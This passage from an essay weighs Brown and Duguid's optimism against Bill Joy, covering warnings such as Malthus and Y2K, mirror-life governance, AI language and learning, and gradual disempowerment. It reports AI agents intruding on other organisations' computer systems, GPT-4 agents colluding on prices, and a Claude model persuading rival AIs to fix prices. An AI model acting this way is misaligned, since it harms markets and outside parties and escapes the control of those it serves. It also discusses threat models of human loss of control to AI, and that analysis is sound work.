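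Brown and Duguid's own examples are weaker. In their essay, they claimed that Malthus had helped to prevent famine, but the changes in farming and family size that they credited would probably have come without him. In the chapter, written within a year, they dropped this claim and used Malthus as an example of a harmful warning instead. They say his extrapolations gave a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. Britain's law of 1834 made life in the workhouse deliberately harsh to discourage people from seeking relief. They also quote the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that the Malthusian way of thinking "has much blood on its hands". They conclude that exaggerating a threat can be as damaging as underestimating it, for instance if frightened people come to see civil liberties as a luxury.

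H. G. Wells is a stranger choice, since the essay does not explain what anyone did in response to his warnings, and two world wars followed many of them. The best-documented effect of his fiction is awkward for Brown and Duguid. In *The World Set Free* (1914), Wells described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs". The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, and the next year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on that scale. He did not get the physics from Wells, but he said he knew from the novel what the idea could lead to, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

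In 1939, fearing a German bomb, Szilard helped to write the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. Brown and Duguid admire it as a measured early warning about nuclear technology. But in it Einstein also urged the government to speed up research on chain reactions, and the letter helped to start the American bomb programme. A warning can lead people to build the thing they fear in case someone else builds it first. The case also shows that very large steps sometimes happen quickly, since only 12 years passed between Szilard's idea and Hiroshima.

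The chapter replaces Malthus and Wells with J. Robert Oppenheimer as the self-unfulfilling prophet. He warned about nuclear weapons after World War II, and nobody has used one in war since, but he failed to prevent the arms race.

A prevented disaster also looks much like a false alarm. The essay cites the millennium bug, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000, as a danger averted by planning. Companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been a hoax, partly because countries that had spent much less came through nearly as well. People who believe this may ignore the next warning.

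Brown and Duguid's reassurance could also undermine itself, because people who believe that society always responds have less reason to respond. They recognize this in the chapter, where they write that past false prophecies are no excuse for ignoring new ones, and that society "must take the necessary action to prove them wrong". Their self-unfulfilling prophecy then becomes a request that society act rather than a prediction that it will, which is easier to defend but less reassuring.

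### Mirror life

Mirror life is a recent case that tests both the argument about environments and the one about warnings. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. It does not exist, but in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years.

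In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems depend on the handedness of molecules to recognise and fight microbes, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might not be able to eat them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

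Brown and Duguid count on a replicator's surroundings to restrain it, and mirror bacteria would be dangerous because many of the usual restraints would not work on them. People could not easily add new restraints. Adamala and colleagues think new antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world. They also don't trust safeguards engineered into the bacteria, because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguards and somebody else could remove them.

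Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, disagrees. He told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. If he is right, Brown and Duguid's argument from fragility would apply to these organisms after all. Researchers can study how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules, but they would probably have to make the organism to settle the question.

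There were warnings about mirror life before the one in 2024. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter to *Science*, whose author wrote that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and a 2010 article in *Wired*, the magazine that had published Joy. Neither warning stopped the research. In February 2019, 27 years after the letter, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a leading candidate, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Asimov Press reports that the foundation gave a three-million-dollar grant that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

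The later warning came with a 299-page technical report, the first thorough assessment of the risks. The warning's signatories included 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates, Greg Winter and Jack Szostak. Several had worked towards mirror life themselves, including recipients of the 2019 grant and the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay. Most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Members of the network of laboratories that Brown and Duguid relied on persuaded each other to stop, much as the two had hoped.

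Institutions responded over the next two years:

- *Funders.* Several American funders said that they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main public research funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
- *Scientific bodies.* Some of the signatories set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which arranged further meetings and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. At a 2025 conference on the risks of biotechnology, *Science* reported, "no one argued" that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the dangers.
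- *Governments and international organisations.* The UK government convened experts in January 2025, who wanted regulators to distinguish between useful mirror molecules and anything able to replicate. The World Health Organization called catastrophic harm plausible in WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) and pointed governments to its existing guidance. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board proposed a global forum to agree on "red lines".

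Nearly all of this is voluntary. A funder's refusal affects only scientists who want its money, and the WHO's guidance is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is convening an international group on how to prevent mirror life, but the group can only make recommendations. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover mirror bacteria made as weapons, but not those made for peaceful research. Adamala and colleagues had asked for more, including a rule against research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and possibly new laws. In August 2026, according to a summary by Society Speaks, a discussion site, RAND still found no "concerted effort to govern" the field.

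Speakers at a 2026 panel in Geneva disagreed about what was missing. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account by the foundation that organised it, quotes Adam Day of the United Nations University, who said that people had known about the catastrophic effects of climate change for 30 years. "The problem isn't anticipation", he said, "it's policy lag". Another panellist, Gérard Escher, preferred a few narrow prohibitions to a sweeping global framework. According to the account, much of the money behind the alarm has come from philanthropies concerned with human extinction. This funding doesn't explain why scientists who had built careers around this work turned against it.

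Both sides can cite the case as support. Society noticed a danger at least a decade early and began to act through its professions, funders and international bodies, as Brown and Duguid would expect. But those bodies agreed on relinquishment, and for Joy's reason, that no defence would be good enough. Refusals by principled scientists, which Brown and Duguid had thought a weak remedy, gave the warning much of its force. The proposal is narrower than Joy's because it would let research on mirror molecules for medicine continue, so it comes closest to the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil had suggested.

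Mirror life was easy to give up because it promises few benefits that chemists can't get in other ways, no industry depends on it, and creating it would still take large investments and major technical advances. The technologies Joy worried about, by contrast, would make their developers rich. The restraint also has to last, and the UN board expects further progress to lower the cost of making a mirror organism and widen the range of people who might try. Many of those people will have had no part in the agreement not to make one.

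## Robots, learning and social life

Brown and Duguid's fourth premise is that robots will remain helpers because they lack a social life. This argument combines several claims, some of which have held up better than others. Brown and Duguid say that software agents complement people rather than rival them, that machines cannot learn in any significant way, that computer science is about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old child, and that machines will not threaten society until they can take part in it.

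### The Humanoids 2000 poll

In the chapter, Brown and Duguid support their argument with a poll from the first international conference on humanoid robots, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted in September 2000. Experts there rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five, and their collective answer was zero. Brown and Duguid cite a newspaper report for the poll and don't say how many experts took part.

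Someone can believe that robots will never take over from people without believing that they will stay weak. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab and gave the opening talk, thought they would never take over, but for an odd reason. Brooks (2000) explained in *People are Morphing into Machines* that people were themselves merging with technology, so there would be no people left for pure robots to take over from. That is closer to Kurzweil's forecast than to Brown and Duguid's. Brooks was also modest about prediction, saying of robots that "we're probably completely wrong about how they'll be used in 20 years" (MIT News, *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future*, 2000).

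The results of the nearest large survey since then were less comforting. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. These numbers are uncertain, since another group of respondents gave a median of 10 percent when the question specified that people had failed to control the AI, although this narrower event cannot be more likely. Individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent.

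The answer also depends on who is asked. When researchers put almost the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the median answer before the talks was around 50 percent. Both that audience and people who build humanoid robots are self-selected groups. Still, nobody could now cite expert opinion as Brown and Duguid did. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

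### Software agents

The bots of 2000 searched the internet and compared prices. Brown and Duguid thought them good at gathering and sorting data but inept at anything that required judgement, taste, discretion or initiative. They expected bots to improve without becoming more like people or competing for "our place on earth".

Agents now take on work that needs a good deal of initiative. One common way to measure this is by how long a software task would take a human expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* survey opened in April 2026, the best AI could complete 90-minute tasks four times out of five, and the forecasters expected the task length to at least double by the end of the year.

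Whether such an agent is a complement or a rival depends on whose job it is. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, gives the example of a journalist who has more time to think because she no longer has to transcribe interviews. But Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, which interviews Goldberg, also mentions a November 2025 study that found a 16 percent decline in certain entry-level jobs since ChatGPT appeared. The same program can help an experienced worker and give an employer less reason to hire a beginner. The claim that agents complement people has therefore failed as a general rule, though losing jobs to software is much less serious than the replacement of humanity that Joy feared.

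Brown and Duguid did better on what they called collisions. In 2001 they asked who would be responsible when autonomous bots caused harm by accident, and warned that such bots would blur the legal line between an independent actor and somebody's agent. They expected no significant collisions "around the next few bends", which was roughly right. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website, which had misinformed a customer about fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. The collisions have since become more serious. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, describes several incidents in 2026 in which agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems.

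### Language and learning

Talking machines in 2000 were limited to narrow exchanges that avoided most of the complexity of human conversation. Brown and Duguid described them accurately, but their forecast that common sense would lie beyond robots "for a long time to come" proved wrong for language within about 25 years.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested conversation directly in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They had 284 people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at once, and then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to adopt a particular persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. Five minutes is short, and passing for a stranger doesn't prove understanding, but a system with less language than a five-year-old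 could not do nearly as well.

The claim that machines cannot learn in any significant way has proved false. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*).

Children still learn in ways that these models don't. A five-year-old has heard well under 100 million words, while developers train large models on trillions. A child also keeps learning all day, whereas a model's internal settings usually stay fixed after its release, and it relies on notes and its current input.

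Brown and Duguid thought machines would lack language because they lacked a social existence. Language models learned from text that people had written for one another, and developers then refined the models using people's judgements of their answers. Brown and Duguid were right that language comes out of social life, but a machine could learn it from the written record without having a social life of its own.

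### Robot bodies

Brown and Duguid reported that Toyota, after investing heavily in robotics, was considering putting people back on many production lines. They also doubted that robots would make good dance partners. According to Goldberg, robots can now dance in formation, do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but they can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. He told Nautilus that more than 100 companies make humanoid robots and that hardly any of these robots do useful work.

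Allwork.Space reports that robots in China have started to replace workers in niches such as hotel food deliveries and some assembly lines, but that there has been no large-scale adoption beyond pilot projects. The IEEE Humanoids conference series, which began at MIT in 2000, now focuses on factory labour. Humanoid.guide's *IEEE Humanoids 2026 puts factory labor at center of agenda* explains that walking while handling objects remains hard because the robot has to keep its balance as the load changes.

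Roboticists voted on displacement again at a conference in China, where some 3,000 people heard a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later published the debate as *Humanoids will soon replace most human workers*. About 80 percent voted no before the debate and 90 percent afterwards. Goldberg attributes the shift to the argument that American unemployment had stayed fairly constant through the arrival of the car, the computer and the mobile phone. That argument has nothing to do with how good robots are, and it assumes that people will be better than machines at whatever new jobs appear.

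Brown and Duguid have been right about bodily skill for 26 years, but it would be rash to assume they will be right for another 26. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes another debate that Goldberg moderated, where two of the speakers argued that robots will come to work reliably in the real world by learning from large amounts of data, as machines did with language. Fortune (2025) compares humanoids with self-driving cars. Google showed a prototype car in 2014, and 11 years later its affiliate Waymo was carrying passengers around the same area.

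### The list of social tests

Brown and Duguid wrote that artificial life would remain "primarily a metaphor for" society, and no threat to it, until it could take part in a debate, perform with a choir, attend a class, get through a committee meeting, become a union member, pass a law, organise a cartel or call a constitutional convention. The list is partly a joke, but it is the most testable passage in the essay. In the chapter, they added designing a lab and reaching an agreement, and made the whole list harder by requiring machines to do these things "among themselves".

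Machines can debate with people and with each other. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), assigned 900 Americans to short online debates against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64 percent of the time, leaving out ties. Without them, it did about as well as people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they heard no arguments.

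An AI can easily take a class if that means passing the exam. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading. Markers, who did not know about the test, failed to flag 94 percent of the answers, and on average they gave the GPT-4 answers higher grades than those of real students.

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), by Kyle Swanson and colleagues, describes AI agents that held committee meetings and came close to designing a lab. One agent acted as principal investigator and led a series of meetings with others that played an immunologist, a computational biologist, a machine-learning specialist and a critic. A human researcher set the direction and wrote little more than 1 percent of the words. The agents produced 92 designs for nanobodies, small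 proteins that can bind to a virus. When people made and tested them, two bound better to recent variants of the coronavirus.

Tests in which AI agents form cartels ought to worry people most. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms in a simulated market for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but couldn't talk to each other, and nobody mentioned collusion. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported a more blatant case, in which a Claude model running a simulated vending-machine business persuaded its three rivals, also AI models, to fix prices.

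In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it from a 49-word request. ProPublica reported that by early 2026 the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini.

Machines have done less of the rest of the list. Music software can generate all the voices of a choir, but no singers are involved. No union has admitted an AI, and under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer. No machine has called a constitutional convention.

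In all of these cases, a machine did people's work without taking over their formal positions. The University of Reading did not enrol GPT-4, and ChatGPT had no vote on Porto Alegre's city council. Albania has probably gone furthest. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for it. Brown and Duguid could fairly say that artificial life is still not a member of society with rights and authority of its own.

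A machine may not need to be a member of society to affect it. Brown and Duguid were picturing robots that form a rival society, but a system that drafts laws or sets prices can change outcomes without having any rights, as long as the people who do have rights go along with it.

### Dependence without a takeover

The strongest objection to Brown and Duguid's reply appears in Joy's own article, which quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski. The passage asks readers to suppose that machines can do everything better than people. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions became too complex for people to make. By then, "turning them off would amount to suicide". This would happen without people handing over power or machines seizing it. If people did keep control, he thought, a small elite would hold it and would no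 longer need everyone else's work.

Joy considered Kaczynski's crimes murderous and insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. He raised it with his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is odd reassurance, because Kaczynski expected people to lose control by getting used to such changes. Brown and Duguid never answer the passage and mention Kaczynski only in a footnote to the chapter, as an example of a dangerous individual who had cut himself off from society.

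Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that in a completely free market robots would price people out of the necessities of life. Moravec thought governments could delay this by taxing the robot industries and using the money to support people. He was relying on an institution to restrain a technology, much as Brown and Duguid do.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues challenge that reliance in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows.

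1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI will become able to do most of this work, more cheaply or better.
3. Competition will push companies and states to use it, even if their leaders would prefer not to.
4. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them. Votes, strikes and boycotts will lose force even if they remain legal.
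5. Institutions will not reliably correct each other, because companies can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments can use theirs to shape markets and culture.
6. People could end up permanently unable to influence the systems they live under.

The argument doesn't require a robot species, a treacherous machine or even a disobedient one. It also bears on the checks that Brown and Duguid describe. Shoppers could punish the maker of StarLink corn because food companies needed their money. The biologists who gave up work on mirror life could slow it because few others knew how to do it. If an AI system could do their research, their refusal would slow it much less.

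The first premise has historical support, since governments that live on oil revenue have often been less accountable to their citizens. But institutions serve people only partly because they need them. Norway has a great deal of oil and has stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Most rich countries also support pensioners and disabled people whose work nobody needs. A defender of the argument can reply that these people have relatives who vote, work and pay taxes.

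The third premise looks sound for the AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of their employees wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development if necessary. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, and Hendrix quotes his reason: "whoever wins AI, wins". In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. This shows that public worry alone is not enough to slow AI development. It doesn't show that AI has weakened democracy, because governments ignored majorities long before AI existed.

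Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to the paper's fourth premise. They argued that if AI systems faithfully serve their users, people can ask them what is going wrong and how to prevent it, and will have no reason to let their influence decline. This is a good reply to Kaczynski's worry that decisions will become too complex to follow. It is weaker against the loss of bargaining power, since a worker with an excellent adviser may still have nothing an employer wants to buy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect organisations to adopt AI slowly and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it. On that view, institutions will still need people, at least while supervisors can overrule the AI in practice.

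In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit answered some of the reactions, complaining that people who accept the problem in one part of society tend to assume that another part will fix it. An economist, for example, might leave redistribution to the state without asking what keeps the state serving people's interests. Brown and Duguid's long list of social systems encourages the same assumption. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine largely agree with the diagnosis but think people can act on it by building AI that makes workers more valuable and by strengthening democratic institutions beforehand.

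Robots are still clumsy, which gives people some time, because employers who need manual workers have to bargain with them. But the work of courts, regulators and legislatures is mostly reading, writing and argument, which AI does best. AI could therefore replace most of the staff of the institutions that Brown and Duguid rely on well before robots can do manual tasks such as chopping vegetables.
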